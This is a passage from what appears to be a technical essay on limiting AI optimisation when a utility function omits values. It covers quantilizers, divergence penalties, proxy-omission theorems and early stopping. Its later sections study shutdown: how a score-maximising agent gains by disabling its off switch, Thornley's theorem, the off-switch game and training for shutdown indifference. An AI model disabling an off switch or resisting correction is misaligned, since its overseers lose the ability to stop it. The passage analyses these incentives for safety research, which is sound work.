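An aspiration is more useful for benefits that somebody has thought of, because the user can list an event and require it to happen with at least a given probability. Operators who know about the pension funds could require the agent to prevent a forced sale at least one time in ten, and the agent would do so whenever it could also meet its other targets. No quantilizer provides such a minimum. But upper limits can reduce benefits that the user left out. If a bus planner asks for between 900 and 1,100 passengers,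 the agent has to keep the number from going higher, which also limits how much the buses relieve traffic congestion.

### Two limits used with language models

A language model generates text by sampling, so it has a base distribution over the answers it would give before any further optimisation. To get higher-scoring answers, developers commonly use one of two methods that keep the result near that distribution.

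*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from D and returns the one with the highest U. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. So for every answer a,

P(a) ≤ n·D(a)

Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is under D, which is the quantilizer's cap with 1/q replaced by n. The expected harm that the utility function leaves out is therefore at most n times its level under D. Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-n can return any answer that D can produce, because all n draws might be poor, but the chance of a low-ranked answer shrinks very fast as n grows.

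*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that sampling many answers from a model and selecting the best is unlikely to gain much. A single sample from a model of good human behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples makes both useful and dangerous answers easier to reach. Selecting the best of a thousand answers takes a thousand times the computation of a single sample and provides about ten bits of optimisation, equivalent to halving the set of candidates ten times. The paper suggests that developers would probably gain more by training a larger model for longer.

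A *divergence penalty* subtracts a charge for moving away from D. Writing π for the agent's distribution over actions, the training process maximises

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖D)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a)/D(a)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number β sets the price of moving away. The distribution that maximises this expression is

π(a) = D(a)·exp(U(a)/β)/Z

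where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under D and makes the probabilities sum to one. Each additional β of measured utility multiplies an action's weight by about 2.7. If U has no upper limit, neither does the factor by which π can raise an action above its base probability.

The difference shows up when one trade has an extreme score. As before, trade 4 is the rescue and trade 11 is the crash, with a profit of 50 and an omitted harm of −1,000. Suppose one human trader in ten thousand places trade 11, and the other ten trades are equally likely.

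| Agent | Chance of the rescue | Chance of the crash | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 10% | 0.01% | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 0.1% | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Best of 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Divergence penalty, β = 10 | 8.2% | 0.8% | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| Divergence penalty, β = 5 | 3.9% | 38% | 23.6 | −360.5 |

With β = 10, a system under the penalty improves measured utility far less than best-of-10 does, and it still carries out the rescue almost as often as people do. But it causes a crash eight times as often as best-of-10, because the crash's score of 50 is so far above the others that the exponential weighting outweighs its rarity. Halving β makes a crash the most likely single outcome.

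If the operators cap the profit they count at 10, then at β = 10 the chance of a crash falls to about 0.015%, the chance of the rescue stays at 8.3%, and average true utility rises to 7.5, the highest of any agent here. When the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R, an action's probability can rise or fall under the penalty by at most a factor of exp(R/β). This limits how much omitted harms can grow and how much omitted benefits can shrink. With scores from 1 to 10 and β = 10, the agent keeps at least 41% of any omitted benefit that people provide.

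A quantilizer can get a similar floor more simply. If it imitates people a fifth of the time and quantilizes the rest of the time, it keeps at least a fifth of every omitted benefit in D, and Taylor's cap still holds. In exchange, it gives up a fifth of its advantage in measured utility.

Quantilizing is the best response to one particular kind of ignorance about the true utility. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum post that generalises this result, asks what kind of ignorance would justify exponential weights. Its author did not know, but had not tried particularly hard to find out. A standard inequality for the KL divergence supplies one answer:

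E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖D) − β·log E_D[exp(−I/β)]

The last term does not depend on π, so the agent with the divergence penalty maximises the rest and has the best guarantee of this form. Its operators need to know an exponential average of omitted harm under D, which gives enormous weight to rare disasters. Unlike in an ordinary average, large benefits cannot hide large harms, because even an unlimited benefit only reduces an action's contribution to zero. In the table's example with β = 10, the last term is a deduction of about 908, almost all of it due to the one trader in ten thousand. The guarantee is then useless, but the operators would realise this only if they knew about that trader.

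### Penalties on side effects

Another approach keeps the maximiser but penalises it for changing the world. The agent maximises U(a) − λ·d(a), where d(a) measures how far the action moves the world from a baseline and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method's main attraction is that designers don't have to list every harm in advance, but they also don't tell the agent which changes are good.

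Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and d measures how far a trade disturbs other investors. Let d be 20 for the rescue, 2 for trade 10, 1,000 for the crash and zero for the rest. With λ = 1, the agent chooses trade 9, for a true utility of 9, which is higher than either the plain maximiser or the 0.1-quantilizer achieves in the original example. But the penalty also lowers the rescue's score to −16, below every trade except the crash. A 0.9-quantilizer using these scores would never choose the rescue, whereas with the original scores any quantilizer with q above 0.6 could.

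If the designers use the market before the panic as the baseline, halting the fall counts as a small change and the rescue looks attractive. But the agent then has a reason to resist every later change, including a recovery that other people bring about.

Some penalties depend on what the agent could do next. Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Dima and colleagues offer a related criterion, *disordering potential*, which is the greatest unpredictability that the agent could create from its current state. They recommend avoiding states where an internal failure could throw the surroundings into disorder. An agent with enough buying power to stop a market panic probably has enough to start one, so both methods would tend to keep it from being able to help.

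### Short planning horizons

An agent can also maximise over a short period and ignore everything afterwards, which researchers call myopic optimisation. This removes the reward for any plan whose benefits come after that period. An agent that manages a town's water supply and looks two years ahead gains nothing from buying up its rivals' contracts now to raise prices in five years. The limit doesn't protect against harm done within the two years, or against lasting harm that is a by-product of a quick gain.

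Replacing an old pipe takes 3 units now and saves 1 unit a year for ten years. The town would gain 7 over ten years but lose 1 over the first two, so this agent, which looks only two years ahead, leaves the pipe in place. If the pipe is made of lead, the town also misses out on cleaner drinking water, which the agent's score doesn't include. An agent maximising the same score over ten years would have replaced the pipe for the savings and provided cleaner water by accident. A short horizon therefore gives up benefits that the score omits and that are by-products of long projects, even when those projects would have raised the score in the long run.

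The operators can recover some of these benefits by adding a person's estimate of an action's long-term value to its immediate score. An engineer can approve replacing the pipe if she knows that the replacement will pay for itself or that the old pipe contains lead. If she knows neither, the agent still won't replace it.

It is hard to check whether a short horizon is worth having. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, explain that it can stop a system from learning to exploit its score in ways an overseer would miss. It helps most where nobody would notice the problem, so developers struggle to collect evidence that it has helped in a given case. Shah and colleagues also find that it reduces performance.

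### Whether the limits are worth their cost

Shah and colleagues are more negative about limiting the amount of optimisation in general. They judge that it reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. This fits the rest of their plan, which starts with better oversight of AI systems and favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Better oversight improves U itself, which leaves less to gain from limiting optimisation.

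*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if measured and true utility differ by at most ε for every available policy, the policy that maximises measured utility falls at most 2ε short of the best possible true utility. The bound is 2ε because measured utility can understate the best policy by up to ε and overstate the chosen one by up to ε. If ε is small, an operator has little reason to give up much performance for the protection that limits offer.

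*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly and discounts each later step by a factor γ. The total loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 units out of a possible 100. An example with an omitted benefit proves that this bound cannot be improved. Every action has the same measured utility, but one is truly better by 2ε, and the agent always happens to take a worse one. Limiting optimisation would not reliably help here, because measured utility does not distinguish the better action from the rest.

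However, it is very demanding to require that the error be small for every policy. An error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation finds, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also explains. For general-purpose AI, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to DeepMind's. It argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to harm the intended goal, so developers need a principled limit before they reach that point.

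DeepMind's judgement is therefore reasonable where developers can keep improving U and check it on the behaviour that training produces. It is much weaker where they cannot, especially where they measure "performance" by U. On profit alone, the agent with β = 5 in the table does better than the 0.1-quantilizer, earning 23.6 compared with 10.0, even though it crashes the market more than a third of the time.

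## Models in which measured and unmeasured values compete for resources

In the trading example, the agent fails to help the pension funds but takes nothing from them. Where money, time or attention is limited, an agent can also raise its measured utility by using up resources that supported something its score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, an agent can do great damage by moving resources towards whatever its score counts, without finding any exotic action like the market crash.

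### Why full optimisation takes everything from unmentioned attributes

The model describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible level, called its floor. Raising any attribute increases true utility V but also uses more resources, and the agent can reach only states whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Measured utility U rises with the attributes it includes but omits at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the omitted ones unmentioned attributes.

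Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute that U leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose one of them were higher. The agent could lower it slightly without changing U, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes, which would raise U. The agent would therefore not have settled in that state, because a higher U was still possible.

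Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the measured attribute need not be valuable in itself. Operators who care only about users' satisfaction might measure clicks, because satisfied users usually click more. If satisfying users takes resources that could produce clicks instead, fully optimising for clicks still drives satisfaction to its minimum.

The proof assumes that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees resources. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. They exclude cases where the omitted benefit is a by-product of what the agent is optimising. For example, busy bus routes relieve congestion, and a route-planning agent cannot gain passengers by undoing that relief, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the agent limits its optimisation, it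 gives up some of the relief. Where values do compete for resources, the same limit preserves omitted benefits that a maximiser would use up.

An unmeasured benefit that arises as a by-product of optimisation can disappear once the agent is able to do without it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to an economy run by an AI system that maximises people's consumption of some goods but ignores another that they need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. Providing the ignored good uses resources, so the system cuts it to its minimum, typically zero. If producing the other goods without it requires a technology that does not exist yet, people are safe until that technology arrives. A long record of a benefit rising with the score is therefore weak evidence that it will keep rising under a more capable agent.

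### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the attributes to total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the measured utility.

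The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes it measures, together and takes equally from the other two. True utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes reach 5. It returns to 16 when the measured attributes reach 7 and the unmeasured ones fall to 1, and it ends at about 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left. In this last stage, measured utility rises only from 14 to about 14.1, while diversity and well-being together lose 2 units.

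In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers included. With the numbers above, full optimisation ends at a higher true utility when the score includes more attributes: 10 for one, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three, true utility ends higher than it began, even though the system eliminates the fourth attribute.

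Another remedy is to forbid the agent to change any unmentioned attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eliminates overoptimisation if the designers also define measured utility as the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting levels, because U and V are then equal in every state the agent may enter.

The proof does not determine how much the agent gains. In the recommendation example it gains nothing, because diversity and well-being, each at 7, use up 98 of the 100 units of resources, and revenue and engagement quality already make the best use of the other 2. True utility stays at 16, and the restriction rules out the moderate exchange that would have raised it by 4.

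The agent also has to know which attributes to hold fixed. It resists changes it did not cause, as does an agent under a side-effect penalty that uses a past state as its baseline. Another NeurIPS reviewer gives the example of a growing tree, which the agent has to keep cutting back to its original height.

### When the loss has no limit

The damage depends partly on how far the unmeasured attributes can fall. Neth's main example has two attributes, x and y, which he suggests thinking of as happiness and beauty. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute doubles the resources it needs. True utility is x + y, and measured utility is x alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, full optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and true utility would end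 at about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when such losses have no limit. Its condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit, ignoring the floors, and have a true utility of at least v. This set must be compact for every v, which means that it contains its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or lowers true utility below v.

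When the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete measured utility leaves true utility at or below any level we name, if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true for any search method. When the condition fails, an agent can fully optimise at least one incomplete measured utility without this result.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the true utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

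Neth objects that the theorem does not show a loss when attributes cannot fall far. If two attributes each start at 2 and cannot fall below zero, true utility starts at 4 and full optimisation raises it to 4.25. The agent lowers the attribute its utility function leaves out, but that attribute reaches zero before the harm outweighs the gain.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every true utility with a lower bound. If V never falls below some level m, every affordable state has a true utility of at least m. Without the floors, the affordable states extend downwards forever, so the set for v = m is not compact. To show that this has little to do with the problem, Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 using an order-preserving function. The agent's choices and people's preferences do not change, but the condition now fails.

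This second objection matters because there are independent reasons to think that true utility is bounded. Neth mentions that unbounded utilities cause problems for decisions under uncertainty. A result that applies only to unbounded losses would also not cover most of the cases that operators face.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that take the floors as given. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Full optimisation puts all the unmentioned attributes at their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. It may still improve on the starting state, as it does from (2, 2).

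*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires some unmentioned attribute to start above its floor, and the starting state to be better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. When it holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. A start at (3, 3) meets this condition, because its true utility is 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25, but a start at (2, 2) does not.

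The squeezing that defeats compactness does not affect either condition, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than the starting one.

Given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is still useful because operators can try to work out whether there is anything unmeasured whose complete loss no rise in the score could make up for. Oxygen is one such thing, but the river view from a bus probably isn't. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications, and finds it plausible that no number of papers could make up for their having minimal significance.

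Some omissions do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and measured utility is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up makes room for a unit of y, which adds twice as much to true utility. From (2, 2), full optimisation raises true utility from 6 to its maximum of 10. An agent that stopped at (1, 4) would reach only 9.

Neth measures the loss from full optimisation in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best state that the resources allow minus that of the final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. The ideal loss is therefore 2.40 from any starting state. The actual loss is 1.75 when the start is (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, when it is (2, 2).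 The ideal loss is the most true utility that operators should give up to discover the true utility function and maximise that instead.

Neither measure compares full optimisation with stopping partway. The theorems do not help with this either, because they describe only the long run, not how quickly the agent gets there. A limited agent never reaches the final state, so what it gives up depends on the states along the way. The basic model also has no uncertainty, although Neth shows that the results still hold if each attribute stands for an expected value.

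### Stopping too soon and too late

Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) and leaves beauty unchanged until the resources run out. After that, it gives up only as much beauty as each gain in happiness requires.

| Measured utility, x | Beauty, y | True utility | Compared with the start | Shortfall from the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3.20 | 3.00 | 6.20 | +0.20 | 0.44 |
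| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | +0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 | +0.40 | 0.24 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | −1.10 | 1.75 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 2.40 |

The agent loses true utility by stopping on either side of the peak. It gives up 0.38 by stopping at 3.2 and 0.18 by stopping at 3.8. Small overshoots lose little because gaining a unit of happiness initially means giving up about 1.5 units of beauty, though this rises to 19 by the end. All of the loss relative to the start occurs in the last fifth of the rise in measured utility, from 4.00 to 4.25.

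An agent that stops at the peak comes within 0.06 of the best possible state, even though its score ignores beauty. If its operators know when to stop it, they would gain almost nothing more by learning the exact true utility.

They cannot locate the peak from measured utility, because x rises smoothly throughout. The peak also depends on the starting point. An agent that behaves the same way should stop at x = 4.00 if it starts from (2, 2), and at x = 3.32 if it starts from (1, 4). The model doesn't guarantee such careful behaviour either. Actual Balance allows an agent to waste beauty from its first step, which could make things worse immediately.

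*Early stopping* means ending optimisation before the score reaches its maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a rule for it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. They treat each reward function as a direction in the space of possible behaviours, so the error in the measured reward is the angle between it and the true reward. The operators must supply an upper limit θ on this angle. The agent continues while each unit of change in its behaviour raises the measured reward by at least sin θ times the most that a unit of change could raise it. It stops when the gain falls below that threshold, because the next step would lower at least one reward that lies within θ of the measured reward and so could be the true one.

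The same geometry applies to happiness and beauty. Measured utility points along x and true utility points diagonally, so the angle between them is 45° and the threshold is about 0.71. While the agent is using spare resources, it changes only x and the ratio is 1. When it has to give up beauty, the ratio drops to 0.55, so the rule stops it exactly at the peak of true utility. If the operators had overestimated how closely their score matched true utility and set θ at 10°, the threshold would have been 0.17 and the agent would have continued until true utility fell to about 5.7.

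The rule can also stop an agent too soon. If beauty were worthless, the agent would still stop at x = 3.58 and forgo 0.66 units of happiness. Karwowski and colleagues explain that continuing past the stopping point would usually lower only one of the possible true rewards and raise most of the others. In their experiments, early stopping gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential. Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", is to stop when people notice that things are getting worse. This doesn't require an angle, but it depends on people noticing the decline.

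*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a more general argument for limits, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can convey about the true reward, some measured reward will improve on present performance if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. People still have to find that measured reward and the right constraint.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose proof concerns long-tailed gaps between score and goal, also estimated how strictly an agent can safely select. In their model, the gaps are random and nothing competes for resources. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, stricter selection keeps helping, but by less and less. If the gaps are long-tailed and the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely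 requires a correlation of 0.99995. Operators of a quantilizer could treat these percentages as lower limits on q.

When happiness and beauty compete for resources, a past correlation between them makes optimising for happiness look safer for beauty than it is. While resources are plentiful, an agent can raise happiness without reducing beauty, so data from that period would not show the conflict. Even a nearly perfect correlation would not show how much beauty the agent will sacrifice once resources run out.

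### Including a value but giving it the wrong weight

Adding every missing attribute to the score does not completely solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied measured utilities that rise with all the attributes people value but trade them off incorrectly. Fully optimising such a utility at least reaches a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But they prove that if a bad state of this kind exists, some such utility leads to it. For example, a restaurant agent with a fixed budget, whose measured utility rises with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that such a utility exists, not how likely designers are to choose one.

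The happiness and beauty example suggests that a rough estimate of an omitted value can recover most of the loss, but a token weight may recover none of it. If the score counts beauty at a twentieth of its worth, as x + 0.05y, full optimisation ends in the same state as with x alone. Producing the first unit of beauty would mean giving up slightly more than 0.05 units of happiness, so the agent produces none. If the score counts beauty at half its worth, full optimisation reaches a true utility of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best.

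Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one possible way to limit the danger. Suppose people divide the resources in ten equally likely ways, with x at 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4.0, and y as high as the remaining resources allow. The 0.1-quantilizer always chooses x = 4.0, for a true utility of 6.00, compared with 4.25 for the maximiser and an average of 5.86 for the imitator. At q = 0.4, the quantilizer averages 6.43. It does this without any information about beauty, because nobody in the base distribution gives beauty up entirely. If people in the top tenth did, the 0.1-quantilizer would too.

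## Correcting omissions by shutdown and a revised utility function

A limited agent gives its operators time to correct omissions in its utility function, U. A maximiser may crash the market on its first morning. If the harm that human traders do outside the score averages 0.2 a month, and harms add up, Taylor's bound limits the average harm from a 0.1-quantilizer to 2 a month. The operators can watch the agent work, stop it when they find that U omits something, add the missing term and restart it. If this works, an incomplete utility function is a temporary problem, and so is whatever the agent gives up because of it.

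Shutting down the agent and revising its utility function recovers a forgone benefit only if somebody notices that the benefit is missing, the agent accepts being shut down, the new utility function captures what the old one left out, and the benefit is still available. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, all four would be met only about 41% of the time.

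### When regular updates provably work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of competing resources to let a person step in at regular intervals. Each time, the person sees everything that has happened so far and either keeps the measured utility, replaces it or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off at once. The agent could destroy a great deal of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain on a measured one, so running it for any length of time might leave people worse off.

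They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only as far as its gains on the measured ones require. They also define an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is roughly the true utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. They prove that if U contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough step that raises U also raises V, because the agent is moving resources from where they matter less to where they matter more. Sensitivities change as resources move, so the person has to choose a new U before the agent goes too far.

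In the recommendation system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), because the resource limit applies to the attributes' squares. Revenue and engagement quality, which start at 1, have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, which start at 7. The designers are right to measure only revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, where the sensitivities are equal. If the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 6, diversity and well-being fall to about 3.7, and the designers should be measuring those two instead.

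This procedure guarantees improvement, but not the best possible result. To reach the best result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the person put only the most and the least sensitive attributes into U, while the agent holds all the others fixed. In the example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, and the second could do the same with well-being and engagement, which would bring true utility to its maximum of 20.

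Neth objects that this second procedure requires the measurements whose absence created the problem. Each attribute may have to enter U at some point, so the operators must be able to measure all of them. To calculate sensitivities, they must also measure true utility, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. The agent must also keep constant some attributes that perhaps nobody can measure. Neth also objects to the proof's reliance on compactness.

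The objection is weaker against the first procedure, which doesn't require the agent to hold anything fixed. To choose the attributes, its operators only need to rank sensitivities, and people can often rank things they can't measure. For example, a town council knows that clean water matters more than a new fountain. But the operators must still step in often enough to keep up with the agent's changes to the world, and their ranking has to include everything that matters. If nobody has listed the attribute with the highest sensitivity, the theorem's condition fails and the agent may lower true utility from its first step.

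Neth considers two other remedies. The first is to specify no utility function and require only that the agent's preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, such as preferring a to c whenever it prefers a to b and b to c. Such an agent maximises some utility function, but the axioms don't determine which, and an agent that kills everyone could satisfy them. The second is to use several proxies and make sure the agent does well on all of them. This helps with omissions that at least one of the proxies covers.

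### Noticing that something is missing

Under Neth's weaker rule, "chill optimization", people stop the agent when they notice a decline, try to build a better utility function U, and repeat. The rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the starting one, because true utility might fall immediately. But it keeps them from running the agent for years after the score has stopped being useful.

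The operators may still notice the omission too late. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent that starts from (3, 3) has lost its whole gain by the time measured utility reaches 4.00, so the operators may keep none of it if the effects are slow to appear.

The operators also have to know what caused the decline. As Neth explains, an agent may be doing good while an adversary or a natural disaster makes things worse overall. Operators who didn't know this would stop a useful agent. In public policy, people may keep optimising a measure they know is failing, for legal or institutional reasons.

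The rule has a more basic problem with forgone benefits, because only a fall in true utility triggers it. A trading agent that ignores the pension funds makes a small profit every day, so true utility keeps rising, but more slowly than it could. The operators see no decline, so even if they followed the rule perfectly, they would let the agent run for ever.

Limited optimisation can also make an omission harder to detect. Suppose true utility varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 10, and the operators act once the average loss is twice its standard error. A loss of 5 a month then takes about 16 months to detect and adds up to 80, while a loss of 1 a month takes about 400 months and adds up to 400. The smaller monthly loss leads to a larger total because detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the monthly loss. Limiting the harm done each month therefore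 does not limit the total harm done before the operators correct the omission. A limited agent is still much safer where a single action could do irreversible damage.

The operators need a baseline for the agent's results, which they could get by leaving a tenth of the trading to people. If the human traders sometimes halt a panic and the agent never does, the operators can detect the difference, provided they check the pension funds as well as the profits.

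### What delay costs

Suppose the agent is forgoing a benefit worth 5 a month, and each monthly review has a probability p of noticing it. If the reviews are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average, so the expected loss before anyone notices is

5/p

Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the average delay from five months to a hundred and the loss from 25 to 500. At the lower rate, there is a 55% chance that nobody has noticed after five years.

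An obvious harm of the same size leads to a much smaller loss, about 5.6 on average if each review has a 90% chance of catching it. A correction plan that works well on accidents and complaints may therefore work badly on missed opportunities, even when the two are equally important.

The operators will not usually know p. Suppose they think that 0.2 and 0.01 are equally likely. The expected loss is then the average of 25 and 500, which is about 263. Using the average value of p, 0.105, would give a loss of only about 48. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the benefit is hard to notice. Improving reviews that already work well therefore recovers little. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the loss by 12.5, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces it by 250.

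More frequent reviews help only if each one gives a new chance to notice the omission. Four meetings a month at which the same people examine the same profit figures are not four independent reviews. If nobody collects information about the benefit, p is zero and the loss has no limit.

### Whether the agent accepts being stopped

Suppose the operators notice the omission and decide to stop the agent. An agent that maximises U has a reason to prevent this if it expects to score more by running, even if it doesn't value its own survival. For example, if it would score 10 tomorrow by running, and disabling the off switch lowers its score by 1 but removes a 50% chance of shutdown, then disabling the switch raises its expected score from 5 to 9.

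In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem and its six assumptions. Most are standard conditions of rational choice, such as transitive preferences, and one is that the agent doesn't care, apart from the consequences, whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. An agent that meets these assumptions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown, it will press the button itself. It will leave the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two.

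Thorstad doubts that this makes dangerous agents hard to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. This is a fair reply to the claim that capable agents in general will resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to an agent that acts only on U, unless U already gives weight to what people want.

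A quantilizer's base distribution gives some protection against it disabling its off switch. If one human trader in ten thousand would disable the switch, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in a thousand. But if it has the opportunity in a thousand separate decisions, the chance that it does so at least once can reach 63%. Leaving the switch alone is also only part of corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent in 2015 as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

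### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its own goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the *off-switch game*. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to maximise true utility, and it treats the person's decision as evidence of what that is.

Suppose the agent is considering a trade that it believes has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who knows the true value, the person will allow the good trade and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general,

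E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0)

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the best choice the agent can make on its own. An agent that trusts the person's judgement therefore never expects to lose by leaving the person in control of the switch.

The result depends on that trust. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the agent does better by acting alone once e exceeds one third. The result also depends on the agent being unsure whether the trade is good. An agent that is sure gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might decide wrongly. An agent that treats U as the whole of true utility is in this position.

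Shutdown can also remove benefits that the utility function omits. Suppose an agent has correctly worked out that steady buying would help the pension funds, but its supervisor doesn't know about them. She sees it buying in a falling market and switches it off. If the agent treats her decision as reliable evidence, as its designers wanted, it concludes that the buying was a mistake and stops halting panics.

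### Agents that are indifferent to when they are shut down

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. If a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down, such an agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never a longer one to a shorter one or the reverse. This condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

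Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training such agents in small grid worlds. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the run. It plays the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward if it chooses it again and about 1.11 times the basic reward if it switches. The agent cannot tell how many runs it has played, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy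 is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can within that length.

In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and reliably collected the best coin available whether or not they pressed it. They learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so Thornley and colleagues describe the "shutdownability tax" as small.

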